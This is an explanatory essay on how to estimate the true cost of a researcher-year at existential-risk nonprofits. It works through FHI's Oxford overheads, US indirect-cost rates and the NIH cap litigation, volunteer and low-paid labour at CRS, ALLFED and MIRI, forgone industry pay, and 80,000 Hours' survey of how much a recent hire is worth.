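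Critics in the discussion complained that some FHI staff worked on subjects with little connection to existential risk. Bostrom blamed a lack of unrestricted money, which he said forced FHI to apply for academic grants and do the work they required. An unrestricted gift might therefore have produced more relevant research than the average pound in FHI's budget. In 2014, more than 80 percent of FHI's funding still came from industry and academic funders, and most of its researchers worked under fairly substantial constraints.

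A gift can relieve those constraints without adding a researcher-year. Suppose a researcher spends half the year on work that only the funder wants, and a donor pays £77,000 to replace the grant. FHI gains half a year of relevant research, so a full year of relevant research costs £154,000. The donor gets better value if FHI can use the old grant to hire someone else.

Another commenter pointed out that fundraising costs can also make marginal results differ from average ones. Two organisations might each spend $500,000 and achieve the same amount, although one spends $250,000 of it on fundraising. That organisation achieves as much with $250,000 of programme spending as the other does with $500,000, so an extra gift should achieve twice as much there if it goes entirely to programmes.

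### What the other £280,000 paid for

Althaus noticed that FHI's estimated budget of £462,000 was far larger than its payroll. An older FHI report suggested salaries of about £50,000 for the director, £45,000 for research fellows and £20,000 for project officers. He estimated the payroll at about £180,000, which left roughly £280,000 unexplained.

According to Shulman, the university and its department took a share of many of FHI's grants and also charged it for facilities, possibly including a high rent for its offices. FHI's money also had to cover conferences, workshops, travel by staff and perhaps visitors, and on-costs such as pension contributions, which would not appear in a list of salaries.

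These costs probably explain only part of the gap. At the 2014 rate of £77,000 each, which includes nearly everything on Shulman's list, four researchers would have cost £308,000. That leaves £154,000 unexplained, even before adjusting for inflation between 2009 and 2014. A large conference or the extra cost of a professor's salary could explain some of it.

FHI may also not have spent all the money. Althaus found that in 2006-07 it had a budget of £263,113 but spent £135,815, or 52 percent. If it spent the same proportion in 2008-09, its costs were about £238,000, or £79,000 for each of three researchers. This estimate is only an illustration, because underspending in one year is weak evidence of underspending in another, and Althaus wondered whether he had misread the tables.

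Sotala doubted that FHI had left money unspent, because others had said it would hire more people if it could afford them. But an institute can have unspent money and still be short of funds. A three-year grant may arrive in one payment, a funder may restrict its grant to one project, and a careful director may not offer a two-year contract until the institute has the money for the second year's salary. In 2014, FHI was using its reserves to pay two researchers who were between grants.

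Unspent money later became a much bigger problem. Open Philanthropy gave FHI £13.3 million in 2018, but Sandberg reports that a large part of it remained unspent because Oxford's philosophy faculty lacked the staff to process new hires and then froze hiring. The freeze began in 2020 and also covered fundraising. Many researchers left, and the institute closed in April 2024. A donor who had divided the grant by £77,000 would have expected about 173 researcher-years, far more than FHI could supply under those conditions.

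Dealing with the university also took staff time. One FHI administrator jokingly coined a unit, "the Oxford", for the work of reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. At five minutes an email, that is about 26 hours. The university did not bill FHI for those hours, but FHI paid the administrators who worked them.

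### How universities price a researcher

A university cannot easily measure how much of its heating, library or payroll office one researcher uses, so it adds a standard amount to a project's direct costs (those it can assign to the project, such as salaries and travel). The amount depends on the country and the funder.

British universities use full economic costing, which adds a share of the cost of buildings and central services to a project's direct costs. The research councils, which distribute public money, normally pay 80 percent of the total, and the university covers the rest. The "full economic cost" leaves out donated labour, so it is narrower than what health economists call economic cost.

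Donors to British universities often pay less than the full economic cost of a researcher. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that full economic costing made a researcher-year considerably more expensive, but that FHI could usually get it waived for posts funded by philanthropists. Oxford instead charged £8,000 a year for infrastructure, plus office rent. FHI's figures of £55,000 and £77,000 include both charges, so a research council would have paid more than a donor for the same person.

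In the United States, each university negotiates an indirect-cost rate with the federal government. The rate is a percentage added to direct costs, excluding some items such as large equipment. *Courts and Congress Double-Lock NIH Indirect Cost Rate Protections* (Klein, 2026) reports that major research universities typically have rates of 50 to 65 percent. At a 50 percent rate, $100 of direct costs brings another $50 for indirect costs, so overhead is a third of the total, not half as people often assume.

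Many foundations set a much lower limit. *AI As Software Broad Analysis*, George Mason University's proposal to Open Philanthropy for three years of work by Hanson from 2016, budgets $240,478 in direct costs and $24,048 in indirect costs, because the funder limited indirect costs to 10 percent of direct costs. At a rate of 50 percent, the indirect costs would have been about $120,000, or $96,000 more.

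To show how each rule affects the price, we can use the imaginary institute's figures for a researcher, which are $90,000 in salary, $18,000 in on-costs and $12,000 for equipment and travel. These direct costs total $120,000. If the researcher's share of buildings and central services actually costs the university another $60,000, the full cost is $180,000.

| Rule | The funder pays | The university covers |
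|---|---|---|
| US negotiated rate of 50 percent | $180,000 | Nothing |
| UK full economic costing, with 80 percent paid | $144,000 | $36,000 |
| Cap of 15 percent | $138,000 | $42,000 |
| Philanthropic cap of 10 percent | $132,000 | $48,000 |

The £8,000 charge FHI described in 2014 would have a similar effect to a 10 percent cap. It was about $13,000 at the exchange rate in the interview, so the funder would pay $133,000 plus rent.

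In general, if *D* is the direct cost, *R* is the university's true indirect-cost rate and *r* is the rate the funder pays, then:

funder's price = *D* × (1 + *r*)

university's share = *D* × (*R* − *r*)

The university may cover its share from tuition fees, its endowment or other income. It may instead ask the institute to cover it, in which case donors who give unrestricted money pay the overhead above another funder's cap.

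The hypothetical independent institute spends about $154,000 per researcher-year, all of it from donors. A donor whose grant has a 10 percent cap would pay $22,000 less for the same researcher at the university, but the researcher's full cost there is $26,000 higher, so the university covers $48,000. The donor gains if the university would otherwise have spent that money on something the donor considers less valuable, such as a new sports hall, but may gain nothing if it would have supported another existential-risk researcher.

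But the $48,000 is probably too high for a philosopher or a mathematician. COGR, AAU and APLU (2026), three associations of American universities, list animal care, research security, cybersecurity and compliance among the services that indirect costs support. Someone who needs a desk and a library uses little of this, but a campus-wide rate charges their grant as if they were an average researcher. If their indirect costs are really $25,000, the university has to cover $13,000 itself under a 10 percent cap, while the funder overpays by $35,000 under the negotiated rate.

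Caps also encourage institutes to reclassify costs. If the university lists $20,000 of rent and administrators' time as direct costs, the direct total rises to $140,000, and a funder with a 10 percent cap pays $154,000 instead of $132,000 for the same services. A donor comparing two proposals should therefore look at the total price of a researcher-year and what it includes, and give little weight to the overhead percentage.

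George Mason University's budget also shows that on-costs can vary within a year for the same person. The grant paid for 2.25 months of Hanson's time during the academic year and 1.5 months each summer. The university added 33.1 percent to his academic-year salary for benefits, but only 7.3 percent to his summer salary, for payroll tax. Including these additions, a month of his time cost about $12,300 in term and $9,600 in summer. Multiplying the summer figure by 12 would understate the cost of employing him for a year, because it leaves out most of his benefits.

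Tenured professors can also do research that no grant pays for. Hanson wrote in his proposal that nobody had deliberately funded his previous project, a book on a future economy of simulated human brains, and that it needed few resources beyond his time. Tenure let him allocate most of that time as he chose. Dividing the grants for the book by his years of work would give a cost of zero per researcher-year, although the university paid his salary throughout.

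But a professor's free time is limited. Hanson wrote that without a grant he could still do the new project, but would more likely choose one of his other ideas. The grant therefore paid partly for a change of subject. If his other research would have been just as useful, the donor gained little, whatever the cost per month.

### The attempt to cap US rates at 15 percent

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, tried in 2025 to replace negotiated rates with a single rate of 15 percent. For the researcher in the example, the university would have had to cover $42,000 a year that NIH had paid. Groups that study pandemics are more exposed to such a change than groups that study AI, because they are more likely to apply to NIH.

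Several states and university associations sued over the NIH's cap on indirect cost rates, and a district court blocked it permanently. An appeals court upheld that decision on 5 January 2026. According to Venable's *First Circuit Holds NIH Rate Caps Unlawful* (2026), the court found that the cap broke a condition Congress had attached to the health department's budget every year since 2018, and that it was inconsistent with the department's own rules on indirect costs.

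The government did not take the case to the Supreme Court. It also dropped its appeals over similar caps at the Department of Energy, the Department of Defense and the National Science Foundation, according to FABBS's *Trump Administration Forgoes Appeal in NIH F&A Rates Case, Leaving Injunction in Place* (2026). Negotiated rates did not change in 2025, but the president's budget request for 2027 included the 15 percent cap. R&D World reports that the 2026 spending laws separately barred changes to how universities recover these costs, but only until 30 September.

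The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has since proposed a less direct way to reduce these payments. Its draft rule on federal grants leaves negotiated rates alone, but would stop grants from covering various costs and tell agencies to prefer universities with lower rates, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Grants could pay for attending a conference only if the agency had expressly approved it, according to COGR, AAU and APLU. ACE's *White House Proposal Signals Major Shift for U.S. Research Enterprise* reports that the administration had hoped to finish the rule by 1 October. It was still a proposal on 7 December 2026, when *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say* (McLean, 2026) described experts' objections.

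This does not change what a foundation with a 10 percent cap pays today, but it could affect such foundations later, because a university that recovers less from the government has less money to spend on grants that do not cover their overhead. If a university raised the foundation's rate from 10 to 30 percent, the researcher in the example would cost the foundation $156,000 instead of $132,000, and the advantage over the independent institute would disappear.

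## What happens at organisations that rely on volunteers and low pay

A university can cover part of a researcher's cost from its other income, while some small independent groups spend less because their people work unpaid, for low pay or for very long hours. A donor needs to know which of these explains an unusually low budget, because each requires a different correction.

### Seven people for $200,000

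The Center for Reducing Suffering (2025) is a nonprofit that studies how to prevent the worst forms of suffering, including future suffering on an astronomical scale. In a November 2025 fundraising post, it said its past budget was about $125,000 a year and that it expected to need at least $200,000 the next year, because four people had just joined the existing three. A reader, OscarD, asked how seven people could cost so little, since some organisations would spend as much on one salary.

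Tobias Baumann, a co-founder, replied that many of the seven worked part time, so the centre had only around five full-time equivalent staff. He added that he did not need a regular salary and that pay was generally "on the moderate side".

With a budget of $200,000, the centre costs about $29,000 per head but $40,000 per FTE. If Baumann works full time unpaid, the other four FTE cost $50,000 each. Dividing the old budget of $125,000 by the new team of seven would give about $18,000 per head, which is wrong for any year because that budget paid for a smaller team.

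Baumann gave part-time hours as the main reason for the low budget, but this is true only if the market benchmark for a full-time researcher is below about $67,000. At the imaginary institute, a full-time researcher costs $108,000 in salary and on-costs, so seven would cost $756,000 and 5 FTE would cost $540,000. Part-time hours therefore explain $216,000 of the difference between $756,000 and the centre's budget, and low or absent pay explains the other $340,000.

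The Center for Reducing Suffering also has almost no overhead. Its *2024 Financial Report* (2024) lists spending of £89,939 from January to October, of which £89,040 went on salaries and work tests for job applicants. The report has no line for rent, so staff presumably provide their own workspace, another cost missing from the accounts.

Spending at that rate for a full year would come to about £108,000, but the actual total may have been higher. According to the report, the centre had £172,455 available, spent £89,939 and carried forward £57,646, which leaves £24,870 unexplained. If the centre spent that in November and December, its total for the year was about £115,000. The extra £7,000 would raise the cost per person by 6 percent.

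A new donation would probably buy less work than the $40,000 average suggests. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) says that $200,000 would support the equivalent of three full-time team members, or about $67,000 each. Some of that money may also pay for the training fellowship and events mentioned in the appeal. But at the average, $200,000 would support five full-time people, two more than the centre says it could. The average includes Baumann's unpaid time, which a donation can't buy more of.

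### ALLFED and costs in other people's accounts

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) studies how to feed everyone after a nuclear war or a collapse of industry. *Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) Progress Report* (Denkenberger, 2018) announced its first full-time employee, Finan Adamson, who had already volunteered for a year under a grant from the Centre for Effective Altruism. If that grant paid Adamson's living costs, the cost of that year's work appeared in the Centre's accounts instead of ALLFED's. ALLFED would then have seemed to become more expensive when it hired Adamson, even if the work stayed the same.

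In his 2021 review, *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, Nuño Sempere could not tell whether ALLFED's research was cost-efficient. He writes that he asked for its 2020 budget and number of full-time-equivalent staff but received no answer. He found no budget on its website and no Form 990, and could not tell how many of its people did research.

ALLFED used to work under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that handles money and tax filings for other projects. It has since moved to its own charity, according to *ALLFED's 2025 Highlights* (Garcia, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2025), so more of its finances are now public. ProPublica's *Allfed Institute* lists expenses of $860,831 in 2023 and $1,016,087 in 2024.

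It also lists expenses of $0 in 2022. ALLFED kept working that year, so the sponsor or someone else presumably paid for the work while the new charity collected $379,795 in revenue. The 2023 and 2024 totals may be incomplete too, since ALLFED reported the end of the transition only in 2025. The British register is also misleading, because it shows no income or spending in 2023 or 2024 for ALLFED UK, which is a separate charity.

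According to a copy of its full 2024 tax return on Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofits' filings, ALLFED had no employees. It paid $767,905 to contractors and another $149,839 to Sonia Cassidy, its operations director, who is also a contractor. The return lists 36 people outside the United States, 23 of them in Europe, but not their hours, so we can't calculate a cost per person-year from it.

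ALLFED spent $991,087 in 2024, excluding a $25,000 grant to another charity, or about $27,500 for each of the 36 people. This is far too low for a person-year. Garcia (2025), in *Support ALLFED at a critical juncture for global food resilience*, estimates that one FTE on a research project costs about $80,000 with support. At that price, the 2024 spending would have paid for 12.4 FTE, so the 36 people would have worked about a third of full time on average. This is a rough check because the $80,000 is a later estimate and the count of 36 excludes anyone in the United States.

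Cassidy's pay was for 33 hours a week, equivalent to about $182,000 for 40 hours. Contractors usually pay for their own pension and insurance, so this figure should be compared with an employee's salary plus on-costs.

David Denkenberger, ALLFED's co-founder and president, worked 54 hours a week unpaid, or 1.35 FTE. Adding his hours to the 12.4 paid FTE lowers the cost per FTE from $80,000 to $72,000. Valuing his time at $80,000 per FTE would instead add $108,000 to ALLFED's costs, and valuing it at Cassidy's rate would add $245,000. ALLFED's economic cost in 2024 was therefore 11 to 25 percent higher than its cash cost, before counting its other volunteers.

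Garcia and colleagues write that ALLFED's team spanned 28 countries in 2025 and that many of its members were volunteers. A donor can now find ALLFED's total spending, its directors' pay and a price for one more FTE, but would still have to ask how many FTE it has, which was Sempere's question.

### Sixty hours a week for $48,000

In 2012, people in an online discussion questioned salaries at the Singularity Institute, later MIRI. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran it, was earning $48,000 a year for 60-hour weeks, which he calculated as $15.38 an hour. He said everyone else except Eliezer Yudkowsky earned between $42,000 and $48,000.

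At $15.38 an hour, a year of 40-hour weeks costs $32,000. The institute therefore paid $48,000 for one person-year if we count positions, or $32,000 each for 1.5 person-years if we count hours. Neither figure is quite right if people get less done when they are tired. If Muehlhauser's last 20 hours each week were half as productive as the first 40, he did the work of 1.25 people, and each effective year cost $38,400.

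Some commenters thought that people so committed to their cause should accept lower pay, leaving more money for other staff. Muehlhauser replied that the institute would lose working time if it paid less. On a smaller salary, for example, he could not afford a taxi to the eye doctor and would spend an hour and a half on buses each way. He also said he would have to leave if his salary were much lower, because he could not get by on it.

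A pay cut doesn't lower the cost per hour of work if hours fall by the same proportion as costs. Most staff had earned $36,000 when Muehlhauser joined. Cutting his pay from $48,000 to that level would save 25 percent, but losing 15 hours from a 60-hour week would cancel the saving. Including overhead makes the saving proportionally smaller. If his share of the rent and other costs was $24,000, his total cost would fall from $72,000 to $60,000, and losing ten hours a week would be enough to cancel the saving.

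An occasional three-hour bus journey is well short of that. The risk that he would leave is a better argument, because the institute would lose all his hours and have to find a successor. If the successor worked 40-hour weeks for the same salary, the cost per hour would rise by half, to $23.08, and replacing all 60 weekly hours would cost $72,000 a year.

His critics doubted that he needed the money. One estimated that $48,000 left about $3,000 a month after tax. Rent of $1,500 and food at $600 would leave $900, which seemed comfortable for a young person without children. Another recalled two colleagues who had lived in Silicon Valley on about $20,000 a year. Muehlhauser suspected that they had been spending savings or had unusually cheap housing.

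Someone else asked why the institute did not move to a cheaper city. Muehlhauser answered that San Francisco and New York were by far the best places to hire people and to meet those the institute wanted to influence. If he was right, some of the salary paid for access to those people, and an institute in a cheaper city would have had less of that access.

### What it costs to manage a volunteer

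Someone has to recruit volunteers, explain the project to them, answer their questions and check their work. At a research institute, that person is often a researcher, who then does less of their own research for the same salary. Counting volunteers as extra person-years therefore lowers the institute's cost per person-year, even if the institute produces less research than before.

Suppose the imaginary institute spends 10 hours recruiting each volunteer, 20 hours training them and one hour a week supervising them. Each volunteer works eight hours a week, and an hour of a paid researcher's time costs $54.

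| | Stays 26 weeks | Leaves after 9 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's hours | 208 | 72 |
| Staff hours | 56 | 39 |
| Cost of staff time | $3,024 | $2,106 |
| Cost per volunteer hour | $14.54 | $29.25 |

The volunteer who leaves early costs twice as much per hour, because the institute has already spent 30 hours on recruiting and training. If that volunteer also leaves a half-finished paper that nobody can use, the two volunteers together cost $5,130 for 208 useful hours, or $24.66 an hour. If a volunteer produces 0.4 times as much per hour as a paid researcher, as in the comparison of institutes A and B, the institute spends about $62 in staff time to get what a paid researcher would produce in an hour for $54.

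In general, let *F* be the hours staff spend on recruiting and training, *s* the hours they spend supervising each week, *h* the volunteer's weekly hours and *q* the volunteer's output per hour as a fraction of a paid researcher's. If all of the volunteer's work is usable, the institute gains research only if the volunteer stays longer than:

weeks to break even = *F* ÷ (*qh* − *s*)

In this example, that is 30 ÷ (0.4 × 8 − 1), or about 14 weeks. If *qh* is no more than *s*, the volunteer never makes up for the staff time spent on them. Someone who gives two hours a week at the same productivity, for example, produces the equivalent of 0.8 staff hours and uses one. An institute can recover more staff time by asking fewer people for more hours each, or by giving volunteers tasks that need less checking.

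Projects sometimes lose people partway through, as the Oxford Prioritisation Project did. ALLFED lost a fundraiser after one month, partly because they disliked working remotely. Denkenberger said that ALLFED had learned to tell applicants more clearly that its people mostly worked alone or in pairs, in different countries. The fundraiser was a recruit to the team, but a volunteer who left after a month would have wasted just as much training.

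Student labour also costs money. Garcia estimates that a final-year student project on ventilation in pandemics would cost ALLFED $30,000 for sponsorship, materials and advising. That is three-eighths of the $80,000 for one FTE with support, so the student is better value only if the project is worth more than three-eighths of a professional's year. A student could easily produce that much by doing a narrow experiment well, but may not if the supervisor has to rewrite the paper.

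When an institute loses staff or volunteers, its output may not fall until later. ALLFED submitted 16 papers in 2024 and released 16 in 2025, although it had to halve its budget during 2025. Some of the 2025 papers must have relied on work from 2024 or earlier, so the effects of the cuts may appear only in the papers of 2026 and 2027. A donor who compared spending per paper in 2024 and 2025 could mistake this delay for a large gain in efficiency.

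### What volunteers add besides their hours

Volunteering lets an institute see someone work before it offers them a job. ALLFED had a year to judge Adamson's work, which gave it far more evidence than an interview would. Suppose an unsuccessful hire at the imaginary institute stays for three months and produces nothing. The institute loses $27,000 in pay and on-costs, enough to cover the staff time spent on nearly nine volunteers who each stay for 26 weeks. If it avoids one such hire for every eight or so volunteers it supervises, it recovers the cost of that staff time, even without counting the value of the volunteers' research.

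Volunteers can also help an organisation expand quickly. In 2018, Denkenberger wrote that several of ALLFED's volunteers could do more if it paid them. ALLFED also had detailed plans for spending $1.5 million over the next 12 months, including commitments from people to work for it once it had the money. People like these already know the project, so they need less training than outsiders.

When an organisation hires one of its volunteers, donors partly pay for hours that used to be free. If someone already volunteers ten hours a week and then takes a 40-hour job costing $80,000 a year, the organisation gains only 30 hours a week, so each additional 40-hour year costs about $107,000. That price may still be fair, since an employee is easier to plan around and less likely to be away for exams.

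Some of the benefit of training researchers goes to other employers. The Center for Reducing Suffering runs an introductory fellowship to train new researchers and build the field. If a fellow later takes a job at another institute, that institute gets a better recruit, but the centre bears the cost of the training. A comparison based on each group's own costs and output would count this against the centre.

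A commenter on Sempere's review expected a substantial part of ALLFED's value to come from training people, but also saw a risk that volunteers might learn bad research habits or stay in a less useful field because they had started there. Nobody in the discussion had data on what ALLFED's former volunteers went on to do. A donor would learn more from a list of their later jobs than from the number of volunteers.

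Volunteers can also win support for an organisation. In 2025, one gave a talk about ALLFED at a conference in Vancouver, and another represented it at an event in Nigeria. Without volunteers, an organisation might have to send a paid employee to such events or miss them. This work has some value but adds nothing to the research output, so an analyst who counts only papers will underestimate what volunteers contribute.

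### When the cheap labour ends

An organisation's low cost per FTE can depend on one unpaid person. If Baumann works full time unpaid, he supplies a fifth of the Center for Reducing Suffering's labour, and its cost per FTE depends on whether he stays and, if he leaves, whether his successor wants a salary.

| Situation | Annual budget | FTE | Cost per FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann works full time unpaid | $200,000 | 5 | $40,000 |
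| He leaves and nobody replaces him | $200,000 | 4 | $50,000 |
| His successor earns the average of the other four | $250,000 | 5 | $50,000 |
| All five cost the $67,000 implied by the fundraiser | $333,000 | 5 | $67,000 |

The centre had $75,000 in reserve in November 2025. That would last four and a half months at spending of $200,000 a year, but less than three months at $333,000. A donor who wants the research to continue should ask how much the centre needs now and how much it would need if its lowest-paid people left.

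If Denkenberger left while he was still donating to ALLFED, it would have to replace both his donations and his 54 hours of work a week. By 2018, he had given it half of his income for three years. Replacing his hours would take more than one full-time person, unless ALLFED found someone else willing to work such long weeks.

An organisation with many volunteers is still vulnerable to losing a major funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had provided most of ALLFED's money for years, cut its support after shifting its priorities towards AI safety. *ALLFED emergency appeal* (Denkenberger, 2025) asked for $800,000 to avoid halving ALLFED's budget. By November, Garcia reported that ALLFED had halved its programmes and team, and that it needed about $400,000 beyond what it expected from major funders to sustain its core staff and most important projects for a year. Volunteers might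 be willing to continue after such a cut, but somebody still has to organise and check their work.

Organisations that pay little also struggle to grow, because they soon run out of people who can afford to work for them. Baumann doesn't need a salary, but Muehlhauser had less than $6,000 in the bank and said he would have to quit if his pay fell. An institute that offers $20,000 in an expensive city can hire people with savings, a well-paid partner or very cheap housing, but these may not be the best researchers. Even if the first two or three recruits are excellent, their pay may be a poor guide to what the tenth would cost.

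Sempere found the same issue at the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, which encourages British politicians to consider the long term. The group spent roughly $40,000 in 2020 for one full-time employee, which Sempere thought was very inexpensive. He said that if the group had someone it wanted to hire, funding the expansion would be at the top of his list. He also thought its two existing employees could be paid better.

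Those two views are compatible, but a donor who acts on both has to use a higher price per person-year. If the group spent $60,000 a year on each employee, a gift of $120,000 would pay for two person-years instead of three. The group might still be a bargain, and its staff would be less likely to leave for better-paid work just as they got to know the politicians they were trying to persuade.

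## What staff give up in pay, and whether pay changes the work

An employee who costs $40,000 a year may be giving up nothing or several hundred thousand dollars, depending on what other jobs they could get. Job advertisements, university pay scales and pay policies show what the likely alternatives pay, but they are much better sources for universities and charities than for AI companies.

### What comparable jobs pay

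Lightcone Infrastructure has an unusually explicit pay policy. In 2021 it announced that it would pay staff 30 percent less than they could earn in industry. It expected salaries to start at $150,000 and was willing to pay $315,000 to someone who would make $450,000 in industry. Most of its core staff are engineers and generalists, not researchers, but their pay is a reasonable guide to what a technical person can earn at a nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area.

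Lightcone's 2025 budget included $1.4 million for six core staff, or about $230,000 each. This covered payroll costs as well as salaries, which averaged about $190,000. If payroll costs made up the whole difference, they came to about 23 percent of salary. One reader mistook the $230,000 for a salary and suggested cutting it in half. The median salary was about $160,000, and the chief technology officer earned around $300,000.

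British universities pay much less. Imperial College London's *Payscale for Research grades* (2025) sets a minimum of £49,017 for a new researcher with a relevant PhD, and its two most senior grades start at £82,969 and £94,829. Research officers at LSE, another London university, are in a pay band with steps in the mid-£40,000s, and all salaries there rose by 2 percent from August 2026 (LSE 2026).

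Pay in the wider charity sector is lower still. The median salary was £36,000 across more than 55,000 roles posted in 2025, according to The Global Recruiter's *CharityJob releases Salary Report 2026* (2026). Nonprofits linked to effective altruism can pay well above that. 80,000 Hours' job advertisement *People Operations Associate/Specialist* gives an expected starting salary of £41,000 to £75,000. Someone at the top of that range would earn about £26,000 more than a new postdoctoral researcher on Imperial's minimum.

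Pay at AI companies is harder to establish because much of it comes as shares. A commenter in late 2025 said that senior technical staff at OpenAI earned roughly $900,000 a year in cash and shares. That figure is second-hand and applies only to people OpenAI would hire at a senior level.

### One researcher and six benchmarks

A full-time researcher at the imaginary institute earns $90,000, and a researcher-year there costs about $154,000. The table adds the pay this researcher would forgo under each benchmark, at an assumed exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound. It leaves out the extra on-costs of a higher salary, which would raise the last four results somewhat.

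| Benchmark | Annual pay | Forgone pay | Cost of the researcher-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median UK charity job | $48,000 | None | $154,000 |
| New researcher with a PhD at Imperial | $65,000 | None | $154,000 |
| Most senior research grade at Imperial | $126,000 | $36,000 | $190,000 |
| Median core salary at Lightcone | $160,000 | $70,000 | $224,000 |
| Industry job implied by Lightcone's policy | $229,000 | $139,000 | $293,000 |
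| Senior technical staff at OpenAI | $900,000 | $810,000 | $964,000 |

The institute spends the same amount in every row, yet the highest result is more than six times the lowest. In the first two rows, the researcher earns more than the benchmark, so an economist who priced the work strictly at its opportunity cost would lower the total. If the researcher's best alternative were the $65,000 post, the researcher-year would cost society about $129,000, because the other $25,000 of salary is a gain to the researcher, not a resource the institute uses up.

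The right benchmark for replacement cost is the pay of people the institute could realistically hire, who probably work at other nonprofits or universities. For opportunity cost, it is what this researcher could earn elsewhere.

Lightcone used three kinds of evidence to judge what its staff could earn elsewhere. Some had earned about 1.4 times their current salary in a previous job, and some had received offers at that level. For others, Lightcone asked people with industry experience for an estimate. A previous salary or an offer is better evidence than an estimate, but it goes out of date. By the end of 2025, Lightcone had not raised salaries for quite a while and believed its pay had fallen below 70 percent of industry levels.

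At exactly 70 percent, each employee forgoes an amount equal to three-sevenths of their salary. For the six core staff, that is about $81,000 each on average, or $490,000 in total, which would add 35 percent to the $1.4 million budget. If the analyst instead used as a benchmark other nonprofits whose staff accept a similar discount, the forgone pay would be close to zero. Both results are valid, but the first estimates what Lightcone's staff gave up, while the second estimates how much more it would cost to replace them with people willing to give up as much.

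### Why the best outside offer can overstate the sacrifice

Few researchers could get a $900,000 job. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of hiring in the field, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, while researchers senior enough to supervise them remain scarce. OpenAI's senior pay is a sensible benchmark for the pay given up by a research manager who has turned down an offer from the company, but not by most people finishing a fellowship.

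One solution is to weight the salary of each possible job by the chance of getting it. Suppose the institute's researcher has a 10 percent chance of a $900,000 job and would otherwise earn $229,000 in industry. The expected outside salary is about $296,000, so the expected forgone pay is $206,000, about a quarter of the $810,000 in the table. The researcher-year then costs about $360,000. Once the researcher has a firm offer, the analyst should use the offered salary instead.

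People may also prefer the nonprofit job for selfish reasons, such as more interesting problems, more freedom or more agreeable colleagues. If the researcher would be as happy at the institute on $150,000 as in industry on $229,000, then $79,000 of the pay gap is offset by the better job, and the sacrifice is the remaining $60,000. Some people in effective altruism have taken pay cuts of well over 70 percent, but one contributor to a discussion of these cuts said that, for many people, work that fits their values is worth a large cut on purely selfish grounds.

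An analyst can rarely observe how much someone enjoys a job, so this correction is mostly guesswork. The correction matters less for replacement cost, because if most good candidates enjoy this kind of work, the institute can keep hiring below industry pay without relying on anyone's generosity.

A salary gap can also understate the sacrifice. *Considerations on Compensation* lists deterrents to nonprofit work that more money could overcome, including the difficulty of raising children or owning a house within reach of a Bay Area office on a typical nonprofit salary, and the wish to keep other options open. Two researchers who each forgo $139,000 give up very different things if one is single with savings and the other has two children and a mortgage.

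AIM, which helps people start charities, used to pay participants in its programmes a flat £1,900 a month. According to AIM's *Public service announcement*, participants now choose an amount to suit their circumstances, and AIM expects most to receive between $2,000 and $5,000 a month. It made a similar change for its staff, whose average salary has risen by about £10,000.

Needs-based pay makes cost per person-year harder to interpret. One AIM participant may receive $24,000 a year and another $60,000 for equally good work, because the second pays more rent or supports a family. If the new policy raised the average cost, a donor who saw only that figure would think AIM had become less efficient, even if the policy had brought in people whose better work was worth more than the extra pay.

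### Differences by location

In a discussion of pay in AI safety, one participant said that $150,000 a year could employ three top professors from Eastern European universities. Another replied that a top professor who asked for $50,000 a year to work on AI safety would almost certainly get it, but that such people were not applying.

The saving is proportionally smaller once the analyst includes overhead. If on-costs are 20 percent of salary and every researcher needs $46,000 of overhead, as at the imaginary institute, a researcher on $150,000 costs $226,000 and one on $50,000 costs $106,000. The money for one researcher at the higher salary would therefore fund about 2.1 at the lower salary, not three. Cheaper offices and administrators would raise that number, and extra travel or supervision would lower it.

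Whatever remains is a real saving if the professor could not earn more elsewhere. The usual objection is that specialists compare job offers rather than local living costs. A researcher in a cheap part of Texas can live well on $150,000 but might find a remote job that pays much more. Location lowers the cost of research most reliably where good researchers have few well-paid alternatives nearby and employers elsewhere have not yet found them.

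An institute that moves a researcher out of San Francisco should also subtract the value of any lost contacts from the saving. Such contacts were Muehlhauser's reason for paying to be there.

### What employers say a hire is worth

Neither salary nor forgone pay measures how much an employee is worth to an organisation. 80,000 Hours tried to measure this in 2018, mainly by surveying people at a meeting of effective altruist leaders in Oakland. It asked how much money they would need immediately to make up for a typical recent hire being unable to work, for them or anyone else, for the next three years.

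80,000 Hours' *2018 talent gaps survey* (2018) had 37 respondents, about two-thirds of those invited. Some worked at existential-risk groups such as MIRI and FHI, and others at organisations such as GiveWell and Animal Charity Evaluators. Some organisations had several respondents. The junior roles respondents had in mind included research assistants, administrators and web developers, and the senior ones included founders and directors of research.

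| Type of hire | Answers | 10th percentile | Median | Mean | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 26 | $60,000 | $450,000 | $1,050,000 | $3,210,000 |
| Senior | 27 | $380,000 | $3,000,000 | $7,400,000 | $20,000,000 |

Spread over three years, the medians come to $150,000 a year for a junior hire and $1 million for a senior one. These figures should represent the value of an employee's work after subtracting salary, because an organisation that loses an employee also stops paying them. If a junior employee costs $70,000 a year, the median answer implies that their work is worth about $220,000 a year to the employer. Respondents who forgot to subtract salary would have given answers that were too high.

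Suppose a junior researcher earns $60,000 a year at an institute, could earn $100,000 elsewhere, and is worth $150,000 a year to the institute beyond what it pays. The economic cost of the research includes the $40,000 of forgone pay but not the $150,000, which is a benefit. Counting that benefit as a cost would make the institute look worse for hiring better researchers.

The answers are also weak evidence of value. The 90th percentile was more than 50 times the 10th for both types of hire, and the median for a senior hire had been only $1 million the year before. 80,000 Hours noted that many respondents had probably answered quickly and may have remembered the previous year's results. It advised readers not to change their views much based on these figures.

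Critics noticed that the same organisations were hiring slowly and turning away apparently qualified applicants. *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire*, a follow-up published in October 2018, explained that the survey had asked about people already trained and trusted. A future hire is worth less because the organisation still has to find and train them, and they may not work out. In the comments, the person who wrote the question said this framing was "probably a mistake".

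80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much* (2019) went further and said that errors were probably inflating the answers. People can easily picture losing a colleague, but they may not think of all the ways they would adapt or use the money. Organisations that find fundraising easy also place little value on another donation. If a manager can barely use an extra $450,000, their willingness to give it up is poor evidence of what a donor should pay to keep the employee.

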